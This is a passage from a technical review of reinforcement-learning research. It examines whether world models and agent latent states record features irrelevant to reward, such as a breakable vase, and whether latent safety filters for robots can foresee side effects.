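The game counts also treat small and large gaps alike. In Breakout, the new policies lowered the average score from 8.6 to 7.4 for DreamerV3 and from 161.5 to 138.3 for Simulus, which are small drops compared with the variation between episodes. In Boxing, however, DreamerV3's average fell from 82.7 to −0.7. The new STORM policies scored exactly zero in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns over 10,000 points. A policy that does so much worse than random play has probably settled on useless actions. STORM's results may therefore reflect its poor response to actions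 more than lost objects.

### Why a readable object can still be mispredicted

Both studies include DIAMOND. A linear probe recovers the ball's position in Pong from DIAMOND's activations with an R² of 0.98, yet a policy trained inside a frozen DIAMOND loses the real game by about ten points on average. The researchers may have used different trained copies, but both results could be true of the same copy.

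With real frames, the model receives a new view of the ball at every step, so a mistake in one frame does not carry over to the next. In a rollout, an object that disappears from one generated frame may never return. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of keeping the ball at each step. The ball then has an 86% chance of surviving 15 steps, but only a 0.6% chance of surviving 512.

Zhang's probes also tested for the ball's position but not its velocity, which a model needs to predict where the ball goes next. A model that recorded the position perfectly but the direction wrongly would pass Zhang's test and then predict the ball moving the wrong way, as Simulus did. Zhang notes that probing single frames may miss information about change over time.

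Accumulated error can't be the whole explanation, because agents like these usually learn from imagined sequences of only 15 to 20 steps that start from real states. A new policy also tries actions that were rare in the model's training data for those situations, the same weakness He and colleagues found in MuZero. The policy can then exploit the model's errors, as a planner can.

A world model can have a feature in its state without having learned what changes that feature. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a world model of a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The model's state is an explicit list of values for each of 206 units, rather than a learned summary of images. The values include a timer for how long a unit will remain stunned, which can be read without a probe. Yet when the model ran forward on a trained policy's games, it reproduced only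 17% of the real stuns, and heroes died too rarely by a factor of 2.4. It predicted other features well, including the destruction of towers after further training.

An agent's latent state can lose information even while the agent is still receiving real images. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) fitted a decoder to the frozen latent states of several Dreamer-style agents in three-dimensional rooms. In the images decoded from Dreamer, objects that mattered for the task appeared and later faded, while in those from NE-Dreamer, the agent the paper proposes, they persisted. These are selected examples, but they suggest that probing a latent state at only one moment could be misleading.

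Some models deteriorate more slowly. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tests a latent world model on recorded actions and compares its errors with those of a baseline that assumes nothing moves. The model's error is 9% of the baseline's after 25 environment steps and 19% after 75. But these figures are averages over the whole latent state. If a vase accounted for 1% of the baseline's error, the model could mispredict the vase completely and its total error could still be 19% of the baseline's.

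### Does constant updating explain the gap?

Lu and colleagues suggest how strong agents can contain such weak world models. During training, the model may serve mainly as a local data augmentor, generating extra practice close to what the agent is already doing. New real experience keeps correcting the model as the policy changes. The model then never has to be reliable far from the agent's current behaviour.

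If so, freezing the model while the policy keeps learning should hurt, and freezing it earlier should hurt more. To test this, the researchers extended training to 1.5 times its normal length and froze the model at different points while the agent kept collecting real data.

| World model | Frozen at 50% of normal training | Frozen at 75% | Frozen at 100% | Never frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.0 |
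| DIAMOND | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 20.8 |
| TWISTER | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 |
| Simulus | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| STORM | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

DreamerV3 fits the first prediction best. With the model frozen, its policy lost the skill it had. DIAMOND also got worse, but freezing the model later did more damage than freezing it earlier, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Only STORM's final returns follow the predicted order. Simulus did better with a frozen model than with one that kept updating. Lu and colleagues conclude that updating explains only part of the gap.

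The explanation claims both that the model is accurate only near the agent's current behaviour and that it needs constant correction. The results support the first claim more than the second. Simulus seems not to need the correction, since its existing policy still reached 18.9 after training continued in a model frozen at 100%. A new policy trained from scratch in a frozen model reached only −11.6. The corresponding scores for STORM were 20.0 and −21.0. This pattern fits a model that is good enough around skilled play and poor elsewhere, but the existing policies may have done well simply because they changed little after the freeze.

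Kieto's results support both claims. The battle-game model predicted the right number of fallen towers on its original training data, but 1.79 times the true number on games played by the policy trained inside it. Retraining the model on that policy's latest games brought its prediction to within 16% of the true number. With the policy's training method unchanged, the retrained model raised the share of real games won by 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7). Kieto also found that when a policy began to exploit the model's errors, its real results collapsed, but no measurement inside the model, including predicted reward, revealed the problem.

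### An extra loss for the ball

Lu and colleagues suspected that the models had too little incentive to learn about the ball, so they added a loss that applies only to the ball's pixels:

L_ball = Σ mₚ(xₚ − x̂ₚ)² / max(1, Σ mₚ)

Here xₚ is a value in the real image, x̂ₚ is the model's version, and mₚ is 1 for values that belong to the ball and 0 elsewhere. An image-segmentation program located the ball in each frame. Dividing by the ball's size makes the loss an average over the ball, so a small ball counts as much as a large one. A ball that covers two pixels contributes 6 of the image's 12,288 values. Adding L_ball with a weight of 0.01 to a loss averaged over the whole image makes errors in such a ball matter about 20 times as much as before.

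The researchers trained each model with and without this loss on the same recorded games, using three random seeds, and then trained new policies on the images from the frozen models. They tried three loss weights for each model and reported the one whose policies scored best in the real game. Choosing the weight and measuring the gain on the same scores exaggerates the gain. A fairer check uses their results for a second set of recorded games and keeps the weight chosen for each model on the first set.

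| World model | First set, no ball loss | First set, best weight | Second set, no ball loss | Second set, same weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 | −18.6 | −20.2 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 | −19.7 | −17.4 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Four models gained between 5.8 and 12.0 points on the first set, but the same weights changed their scores by −1.6 to 2.3 points on the second. With new weights chosen for the second set, they gained 1.8 to 4.6 points. Larger weights were often harmful, and DreamerV3 scored −21 on both sets with a weight of 1.

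The loss also made the rollouts of DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER visibly better. In one DreamerV3 rollout, the ball stayed visible and bounced off the paddle correctly. Neglecting the ball therefore seems to be one cause of the failures, but all the policies remained far from a perfect score. The loss requires people to choose the object in advance. Lu and colleagues knew that the ball mattered in Pong, but an unwanted side effect may involve an object that nobody thought to list.

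### What protects a small object that does not affect reward

World models lose track of the ball in Pong even though it decides every point. They should be more likely to lose track of a similarly small object that does not affect reward. This is an inference, since neither Zhang nor Lu and colleagues tested such an object.

In a model like DreamerV3, several factors favour representing the ball. The ball's pixels contribute to the image loss, the ball helps to predict reward, and an agent that tries to hit it collects many examples of how it moves and bounces. Only the image loss would favour representing a vase of the same size that did not affect reward, and the agent might rarely see it break.

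The argument is weaker for DIAMOND, because reward does not train its image model and so does not directly improve its predictions of the ball either. A ball is also harder to predict than a vase, because it moves in every frame and a small error in its direction soon becomes a large error in its position. A vase usually stays where it is, so copying it from one frame to the next would give correct predictions until it breaks.

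Another type of model provides some similar evidence. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes a decoder fitted to a frozen model that had learned to predict latent states. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the images decoded from imagined states consistently showed the block in the right place, but its rotation was blurred and distractor objects were almost completely missing. In a second task, lifting an object, the distractors were missing or in the wrong place, and the paper attributes the misplaced ones to the decoder inventing them. The decoder may also have failed to draw some objects that the latent state still represented.

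## Agents tested on features made irrelevant on purpose

Experimenters can add a feature to an environment, guarantee that it never affects reward, and then check whether the agent's latent state records it. The added feature is usually a distractor, such as a background video. Some researchers have examined agents without a world model, whose latent states only have to support good actions and accurate values.

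### Probing for a background video

Yamada, Pertsch and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Induced Representation Learning*, trained encoders with and without information about the task and compared what information the encoders retained. They probed the encoders in an environment where a randomly chosen video plays behind a simulated walking body. To collect data, they first trained policies to stand, walk forwards and walk backwards. These policies received the body's true state instead of images, so their recorded actions could not depend on the video.

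The encoders then learned from this fixed collection of images, actions and rewards. One type predicted the discounted reward that followed each image, by minimising

Σ (h(φ(xₜ)) − Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ)²

where φ is the encoder and h is a small output network, with a separate copy for each task. The discount γ was only 0.4, so a reward five steps ahead counted for about 1% of an immediate one. Another type learned to predict the action that the recorded policy took. The two losses resemble the value and policy terms that train AlphaZero and MuZero, although no search was involved here. For comparison, the researchers trained encoders without task information, including one that reconstructed images and a contrastive one that learned to match frames from the same recording.

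Yamada and colleagues fitted two probes to each encoder, one to predict the positions of the body's joints and one to identify the background video. The video probe was perfectly accurate on the encoders trained without task information. On the encoders trained to predict rewards or actions, it was less accurate, while the joint probe was more accurate. They conclude that task information filtered out the background.

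The comparison shows that the encoders differ, but not how much information any of them discarded. Reconstruction training encourages an encoder to record the video, so part of the gap may come from information that the encoders trained this way gained. An untrained encoder would have provided a baseline for measuring how much each encoder discarded.

Yamada and colleagues also explain that an encoder shared by several tasks must keep every part of the environment's state that any of those tasks depends on. If each task i depends on a part Sᵢ, the encoder needs the union S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ. A vase would belong to this union only if it mattered in at least one training task, and the agent would then probably still represent it while performing the others.

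### Reward prediction does not always remove the video

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, found that an encoder trained to predict rewards can keep much of the background. They describe an observation o as a combination of the true state s and a visual factor x, such as the current frame of the video. The probabilities of the next observation and reward then split into two parts:

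p(o′, r | o, a) = p(s′, r | s, a) · q(x′ | x)

The video follows its own course, q, whatever the agent does. Given the starting state and the actions, the rewards depend only on the first part, so a network can predict them without x, but it needs x to predict future observations.

The researchers compared several agents. One predicted the next few rewards directly, one learned to match each observation to a later one, and one did both. They also tested an agent with no added prediction loss and two versions of their own method, which predicts the characteristic function of the reward sequence r,

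φ(ω) = E[exp(i ω·r)]

This function specifies the entire probability distribution of the rewards, whereas direct prediction gives only their average.

All the agents trained with two videos. Wang and colleagues then collected 100,000 transitions with 20 new videos and fitted a three-layer network to identify the video from the latent state. They scored the network by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct video. If the videos are equally common, guessing scores ln 20 = 3.0 nats, and any lower score means the latent state contains information about the video. A score of 1.0, for instance, would mean it contains at least 2 nats, enough to narrow 20 possibilities to about three.

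The paper's own method retained the least information about the video. The agent that predicted rewards directly retained almost as much of this information as the agents that learned from later observations. It still performed better than they did with new backgrounds, and its latent state contained more information about the body, so retaining information about the video evidently did not prevent it from retaining what it needed.

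Direct reward prediction and the proposed method both use rewards as their targets, and the video is equally irrelevant to both, so the difference between them must come from something else, such as how each loss shapes learning.

The choice of test videos makes the result harder to interpret. The encoders had trained with only two videos and had never had to ignore the other 20. An unfamiliar background could disturb the latent state in a way that lets the probe identify it. Probing with the two training videos as well would help show whether the agent had learned to ignore those. The encoders in the study by Yamada and colleagues trained with randomly sampled videos, which may have given them more training in ignoring backgrounds.

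### Atari agents without a world model

The widely used PPO algorithm trains an actor and a critic but no dynamics network or decoder. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* includes a small test of PPO agents trained on 50 million frames of each of 22 games. For each game, the test used linear probes to predict variables such as positions, scores and remaining lives from the agent's 256-number latent state. The score was F1, which combines the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

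| Source of the latent state | Average F1 over 22 games |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common value) | 0.11 |
| PPO agent | 0.27 |
| Untrained network | 0.38 |
| Network trained to predict pixels | 0.54 |
| Network trained by the paper's contrastive method | 0.62 |
| Network trained on the correct answers | 0.78 |

PPO scored below the untrained network in 20 games, equalled it in Asteroids and beat it only in Tennis. On this measure, learning to play usually made the contents of the screen harder to read from the network. The researchers call these results preliminary and in need of thorough investigation with other policies and models.

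Pong shows why low probe scores need cautious interpretation. The PPO agent that supplied the Pong frames won 21–0, which is hardly possible without information about the ball's position. Yet the average F1 for PPO's latent state in Pong was 0.09. The probes had to pick each variable's exact value from 256 possibilities, using only a weighted sum of the latent state for each possibility, so they could score poorly even if the latent state encoded the ball's position accurately enough for the agent to hit it.

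Most of the variables affect play, so these probes were not designed to test irrelevance. But in three games, the PPO agent that supplied the frames earned an average reward of zero. If it also seldom or never received a reward in training, almost nothing on the screen affected the rewards in its data, even though the games offer rewards.

| Game | Average reward | F1, untrained network | F1, PPO agent |
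|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Venture | 0 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Pong | 21 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Breakout | 580 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,588 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

In the first three games, PPO's F1 was on average 0.34 below the untrained network's. In the other 19, the average difference was 0.08. This pattern would be expected if training without useful rewards degraded whatever the network initially passed on, but also if the network had broken down in some other way, such as many of its units no longer responding. The researchers do not analyse the games this way, and three games is a small sample. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that a feature survives simply because no reward depends on it.

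The self-supervised networks in the same study also favoured some features over others, so removing reward from the training loss doesn't make an encoder keep everything. Boxing has a clock on the screen that counts down whatever the players do. In frames from random play, a contrastive network called CPC gave an F1 of 0.79 for the clock but 0.04 for the player's vertical position. The network trained to predict pixels gave 0.27 for the clock and 0.43 for the position. A contrastive network can tell frames apart by the clock alone, whereas pixel prediction favours large objects.

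### Which states DQN and PPO group together

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) examines which situations an agent represents as similar, whereas a probe tests for one named feature. It compares PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly, with DQN, which learns a value Q(s, a) for each action and takes the highest-valued action. PPO also learns a value function, but only to make its policy updates less noisy.

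The main task is a maze taken from research on mice, in which six two-way choices lead to a goal. The two agents see the maze from above and receive a reward of 1 at the goal. Both have two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Both learned to solve the maze reliably.

The researchers looked for two kinds of grouping. A pair of states can share an optimal action, or it can be equivalent in the structure of the task. Imagine four squares in a 2 × 2 grid, with the goal at the top right. An agent at the top left should go right, and an agent at the bottom right should go up. These squares are mirror images. If we swap "up" with "right" and "down" with "left", everything that can happen from one square can happen from the other. In symbols, a relabelling g of states and actions leaves the probabilities and rewards unchanged:

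P(s, a, s′) = P(g(s), g(a), g(s′)) and r(s, a) = r(g(s), g(a))

Merging states that match in this way gives a smaller problem with the same solution. The mapping from the original problem to the smaller one is called an MDP homomorphism.

**Measuring similarity.** Halvagal and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They recorded the network's activations in every state, subtracted the average, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair:

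cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) = zᵢ·zⱼ / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zⱼ‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. The researchers averaged the similarity over all equivalent pairs and over all pairs with the same optimal action, then compared each average with the average over all pairs and with its value in the network before training.

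DQN's latent states were similar for equivalent pairs but not for pairs that only shared an action. PPO's showed the opposite pattern. Each agent's pattern appeared before its performance peaked.

Only 2.4% of all pairs of states are equivalent, while 30% share an optimal action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% also share an optimal action, but only 5% of the pairs that share an optimal action are equivalent. A network that grouped only equivalent states would therefore barely raise the average for same-action pairs, so PPO's result can't be a by-product of grouping equivalent states.

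The overlap makes PPO's result puzzling. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% share an action, compared with 30% of all pairs. If a network made all same-action pairs equally similar and all other pairs equally dissimilar, the average similarity of equivalent pairs would exceed the overall average by nearly half as much as that of same-action pairs. Halvagal and colleagues found that PPO's equivalent pairs stayed close to the overall average. Either the difference was too small to notice, or PPO's network organises states by something besides the optimal action.

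DQN and PPO differ in their training data as well as their objectives. DQN reuses experience from earlier policies, while PPO learns from its latest play. To separate these effects, the researchers trained a control agent, Deep SARSA(n), which learns values as DQN does but uses recent play as PPO does. They used a smaller maze with four levels of choices and retrained DQN and PPO on it. Deep SARSA(n) grouped equivalent states, as DQN did, which suggests that learning values matters more than the source of the data.

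Halvagal and colleagues had to give SARSA extra rewards for approaching the goal. Equivalent states are equally far from the goal, so these rewards could themselves have encouraged the grouping. The control also can't show whether the networks represent the structure of the maze or only the values of its states, because, as they note, both produce the same groups in this maze. The plots of MuZero in Mountain Car had the same ambiguity.

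In Cart Pole and Pong, which have no exact list of equivalent states, the researchers compared states with their mirror images. Only DQN represented mirrored states as more similar than random pairs, and the effect was slight in Pong. DQN and PPO both grouped states by action in Cart Pole, and PPO also did so in Pong, mainly in its last layers.

### Similar vectors can still record a difference

Halvagal and colleagues call the networks "invariant" to these groupings, but two latent states can have high cosine similarity and still differ. For example, if the latent states for an intact and a broken vase are (10, 10, 1) and (10, 10, −1), their similarity is 199/201 = 0.99, yet a probe could perfectly distinguish them using the third number. Similarity analysis shows which features dominate a latent state, but it could easily miss a small feature that doesn't affect reward.

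DQN itself must preserve some of these differences. In the maze, 38% of equivalent pairs require different actions, so the network has to distinguish the two states to choose correctly. The difference between two mirror-image squares is therefore relevant to reward, even though the squares have the same value.

In the vase corridor, the two versions of each square are equivalent without any relabelling, and the same actions are best in both. DQN and PPO can therefore both represent the two versions alike, so the difference between the algorithms gives no clear reason to expect only one of them to keep information about the vase.

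The difference between DQN and PPO may matter more for whether the agent represents its own position. The value rises with each square, so DQN has to distinguish the squares. An actor that always steps straight ahead could do so without representing where it is, and might not even represent that it is beside the vase. PPO's critic does need the position, but in the maze its values were less accurate than DQN's. The researchers think the actor's training signal dominated the layers that the actor and critic shared.

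### Transfer to other games

A latent state that keeps more information than one task requires should be more useful when the task changes. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, then replaced the output layers and continued training on another game. The table gives average episode rewards from the end of the runs they compared, with three runs per setting.

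| New game | Earlier game | DQN, new game only | DQN, after earlier game | PPO, new game only | PPO, after earlier game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Pong | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Pong | Breakout | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
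| Space Invaders | Pong | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

Earlier training helped DQN in five of the six cases and PPO in one. But one of DQN's gains was just 0.02, and only the gain from Space Invaders to Breakout exceeded the standard deviation of the scores without earlier training. QR-DQN, a related value-based agent, had more mixed results. Training on the first game for 200 million steps before switching mostly removed the benefit. The researchers suspect this happened because the networks had lost some of their ability to learn.

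The researchers chose these games because all three have mirror symmetry, and they expected DQN to carry it over. They say DQN dropped sharply from Space Invaders to Pong because the direction of the symmetry changed. They also say that the link between grouping and transfer is only a correlation, and that training PPO to group equivalent states would be a better test. The results are even weaker evidence about irrelevant detail, because an agent could transfer a general sensitivity to symmetry without having recorded anything that was irrelevant in the first game.

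Halvagal and colleagues say their method would need changes to work on agents with memory or explicit world models, so it doesn't extend directly to MuZero or Dreamer. MuZero learns values and a policy from the same latent state, so it may show some of the pattern associated with each.

### What actors and critics keep separately

PPO's actor and critic often share an encoder, which makes it hard to tell what each would keep. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, gave them separate encoders and compared the results with a shared one. They used the 16 Procgen games and measured mutual information,

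I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H is entropy. The result is zero if X and Y are independent, and it grows as either reveals more about the other. The table shows how PPO's latent states changed once the encoders were separate.

| Information in the latent state | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the situation | +37% | +41% |
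| Which action led from one latent state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two latent states came from consecutive moments | −96% | +324% |

Level identity is the closest feature here to a distractor, since the agent cannot change it during an episode. But levels differ in how much reward they offer, which explains why a critic would keep information about the level. An actor can often choose well without this information, using only what is immediately in front of it.

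Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs only two latent states, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. If defects occur at random, the current latent state does not help predict the next one. The critic has to represent how many parts remain, because that determines the reward still to come, but that number cannot be used to tell whether the current part is defective.

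The 96% fall in the last row suggests that something similar happened to the real actors, whose latent states contained very little information about what came next. The critic's 324% rise is weaker evidence of prediction than it appears, because a feature that never changes during an episode also links consecutive latent states. An encoder that recorded only the level would score well on this measure without learning anything about how the game works.

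Keeping the level's identity can do harm. Garcin and colleagues prove that the average return on the training levels exceeds the return on all levels by at most

√(2D² · I(Z; L) / |L|)

where Z is the actor's latent state, L the training levels, |L| their number, and D a constant that depends on the range of possible values. An actor that records less about the level has less room to memorise solutions. But the bound concerns performance on new levels, which the training loss does not measure, so it doesn't imply that training will remove the information.

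With separate encoders, the actor gained information about value even though the critic no longer trained its encoder. The researchers found that the observations themselves had become more informative about value. The critic's estimates still guide the actor's updates, and they had steered the agent towards situations that were useful for learning values. The fraction of the available information that the actor extracted did not change significantly.

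The same problem would affect a comparison between agents that treat a vase differently. If one agent often breaks the vase and another almost never does, the second agent's observations contain less information about the vase's condition. A measure of total information will then be lower for the second agent, even if both encoders record the vase equally well. Testing both encoders on the same images, with equal numbers of intact and broken vases, would avoid this.

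### Why a lost video says little about a vase

The agents could not control any of the irrelevant or nearly irrelevant features that Yamada, Wang and Garcin's groups tested. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, a video changes according to q(x′ | x), whereas the condition of a vase changes according to q(x′ | x, s, a), because it also depends on where the agent is (s) and what it does (a). Reward does not depend on x in either case.

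A video takes far more capacity to encode than the vase, so an encoder with limited capacity might have to drop the video and still have room for the vase.

Losses that require an encoder to identify the agent's actions, or that favour predictable features, also encourage it more strongly to record the vase than to record an unfamiliar video. Experiments on videos therefore probably exaggerate how readily an agent trained with such losses would lose a side-effect feature.

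The experimenter chooses the video independently of the agent's behaviour, so the same posture appears in front of many backgrounds during training, and the encoder can learn to ignore them. The vase's condition may rarely vary separately from the agent's position, which would make the vase harder to discard cleanly, and harder to probe, than a randomly chosen video.

Finding the video in the latent state would not show that the agent understands side effects. The video plays the same way whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no effects of its actions to predict. An encoder could record every frame while the rest of the agent learned nothing about what breaks a vase.

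A fairer test would put two lamps of the same size and brightness in one environment, with neither ever affecting reward. The agent would switch the first lamp on or off by passing it. The second would repeat the first lamp's changes from an earlier episode, so both would change equally often but only the first would respond to the agent. The experimenter would then fit the same kind of probe for each lamp, using images in which the lamps and the agent's position varied independently, and repeat the measurement on an untrained network. If training preserved information about the first lamp better than the second, the likely reason would be the agent's control over it. If training preserved both equally well, results from distractors would be a better guide to side effects than they are now.

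## Whether retained features could support foresight of side effects

An agent whose latent state represents a vase can still break the vase without predicting the damage. The agent has to meet five conditions to predict the damage and avoid breaking the vase for that reason.

| Condition | What it requires in the vase corridor | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The encoded latent state differs according to whether the vase is intact or broken | Fit a probe to encoded observations |
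| Persistence | The difference survives unrolling through steps that leave the vase alone | Fit a probe to unrolled latent states |
| Correct prediction | Unrolling the straight step from square 3 gives a broken vase, and unrolling the careful step gives an intact one | Compare both predictions with the environment |
| Readout | Some component computes the vase's predicted condition from the latent state | Look for an output that changes when only the vase changes |
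| Influence | That output affects which step the agent takes | Alter the output and see whether the choice changes |

A probe fitted to encoded observations tests only whether the agent stores a feature. Decoding unrolled latent states also tests whether the feature persists and whether the model predicts how it changes under the actions that the experimenter unrolls. Jenner and colleagues tested whether a stored feature influences the output of Leela Chess Zero, but that feature was a future move that helped to win the game, so it was relevant to reward.

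Small errors at each step can quickly destroy the record of a vase's condition. If the encoded latent state stores that condition as a single bit, a probe on it would score 100%. But if each unrolled step then flips the bit with probability 0.05, the bit is right after k steps only if it has flipped an even number of times, which has probability (1 + 0.9ᵏ)/2. This is 0.95 after one step, about 0.67 after ten, and 0.59 after the 16 steps of Dreamer's prediction horizon, which is close to chance.

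Persistence alone isn't enough either, because a dynamics network that only copied the bit wouldn't update it when the vase broke.

### Safety filters built on world models

Retained features could support foresight of side effects because designers can later add a way to read a feature and let it influence the agent's actions, provided that the world model already stores the feature and predicts it correctly. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) did this for robots in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, and call the result a latent safety filter.

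The designers train a world model on recorded images and actions, and label the images that show a failure, such as spilled sweets. A small network ℓ learns to give a negative number for latent states that show a failure and a positive number for the rest. A second network then learns a safety value,

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. V(z) is roughly the worst output of ℓ that the robot would meet from now on if it did everything possible to stay safe. A negative V means that a failure is already unavoidable, even if the present image looks harmless. The second network learns V inside the frozen world model, so the robot doesn't have to cause further accidents.

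While the robot works, the filter predicts the latent state one step ahead, assuming the robot takes the action its ordinary policy proposes. If V at that state is at or below a chosen threshold, the robot instead takes the safest action it has learned.

In the vase corridor, suppose ℓ gives 1 for an intact vase and −1 for a broken one, and the threshold is 0. After a straight step from square 3, V is −1, because a broken vase stays broken. After a careful step, V is 1. On square 3, V = min{1, max(−1, 1)} = 1. The filter therefore lets the agent stand beside the vase but replaces the straight step with the careful one.

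Nakamura and colleagues tested the design on three tasks.

| Task | Recorded data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car steering round an obstacle | 2,000 drives with random steering | The car stayed safe from 240 of 250 starting states; a filter with access to the car's true state managed 246 |
| Simulated arm lifting a green block from between two red ones | Dreamer's own attempts and 200 demonstrations by people | A red block fell in 20% of 50 runs, compared with 36% without the filter |
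| Real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles | 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets | The arm spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, compared with 11 of 15 without the filter |

In one recorded failure with the blocks, the filter predicted the fall in advance. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but ℓ did not detect a fallen block until step 28.

The Skittles task is the most informative about features that do not affect reward. Its world model learned to predict the output of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, without receiving any reward, and the researchers trained ℓ only afterwards. The world model's latent states still contained enough information about spills, and its predictions were accurate enough, to prevent most of them. The block task is weaker evidence because Dreamer's reward included a penalty for toppling a red block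 and ℓ trained alongside the world model. Either the penalty or the joint training could have led the latent state to record fallen blocks.

The Skittles model's design and training data limit how far the result extends. Each latent state has 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers, over ten times as many as MuZero's for Atari, and the encoder never had to specialise in predicting reward. The researchers also spilled sweets on purpose to give the model examples of spills. An agent that learns only from its own play may have few examples of the harm or of the alternative. The same shortage probably contributes to MuZero's errors for actions it rarely takes.

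Nakamura and colleagues found two cases in which wrong predictions made the filter fail. When the car's training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. When the robot arm handled bags of M&M's instead of Skittles, the filter failed to prevent spills with two of the three varieties. They suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but that the world model had not learned how the stiffer bags moved. They say that a filter can protect only against outcomes its world model can predict, so the training data must include some unsafe behaviour. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this problem and includes an example in which the training data never show the robot entering the failure region.

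In every task, the designers chose which outcomes counted as failures. The world model itself did not mark spilled sweets as worse than a harmless change, such as a crease in the bag. *AnySafe* (2025) still relies on a person to choose the failure, but lets them specify it with an image while the robot is running. During training, its filter treats any image in the data as a possible failure and measures how close the robot is to it by similarity in the latent space. If the encoder gives intact and broken vases the same latent state, a picture of a broken vase will match both.

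### Hazards that the camera does not show

Some harms depend on facts that ordinary camera images don't show. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested world models on two tasks of this kind in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* In one, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. In the other, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. For each task, they compared a world model that received only ordinary camera images with one that also received infrared images or touch-sensor signals.

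They fitted linear probes to the encoded observations to detect a failure that was already happening. The table gives the probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe examples, so guessing scores 0.5.

| World model | Probe for a present failure | Performance on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wax, camera only | 0.626 | The filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials |
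| Wax, camera and infrared | 0.988 | The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials |
| Rice, camera only | 0.988 | Over half of the action sequences that caused a spill had a predicted risk below 20% |
| Rice, camera and touch | 0.988 | Only one such sequence had a predicted risk below 20% |

The rice task shows that a model can record a side effect without reliably predicting it. The models with and without a touch sensor recorded spilled rice equally well, but the one without the sensor had no information about whether the bottle was full, so it often gave a low probability to a spill that was about to happen. A probe for spills on encoded images would have performed equally well on both models.

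Kim and colleagues found a different remedy for each problem. For the wax, they trained a third model that received only camera images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. The camera images still contained little information about temperature, and the researchers estimated that the encoded image carried no more information about safety than before. Yet the filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model had apparently learned that lifting reduces the risk, but it still could not estimate the wax's temperature, so the filter acted earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. Detecting that an intervention is needed is thus a separate ability from choosing one that works, and a probe for the present hazard measures neither which intervention is chosen nor what effect it has.

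For the rice, they did not change the world model but lowered the risk threshold at which the filter would stop the robot. They used 50 recorded spills to set the threshold so that the filter would let through about 12% of spills. This required a threshold of 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. With a full bottle, the arm then poured in 14% of trials under either model. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, it poured in 18% of trials with the camera alone and 60% with touch. A cautious threshold can compensate for missing information, but it also blocks many harmless actions.

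### What a filter cannot recover

The camera-only filters had at least some information about the danger. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that in some systems an encoder can remove every sign of danger while the latent model's predictions remain exact.

A simplified version of their example has a state with two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and an encoder that keeps only x₁. Let safety be h = 1 − x₁ − x₂, with negative values unsafe. Suppose x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ grows in proportion to eᵗ. If x₂ starts at exactly 0, h stays at 1. If it starts at 0.01, h becomes negative at t = ln 100, about 4.6, and keeps falling. The latent state is 0 throughout both runs and the agent takes the same actions, so no monitor that reads only latent states and actions can tell the runs apart. The model's predictions are perfect in both runs, so checking them doesn't help either.

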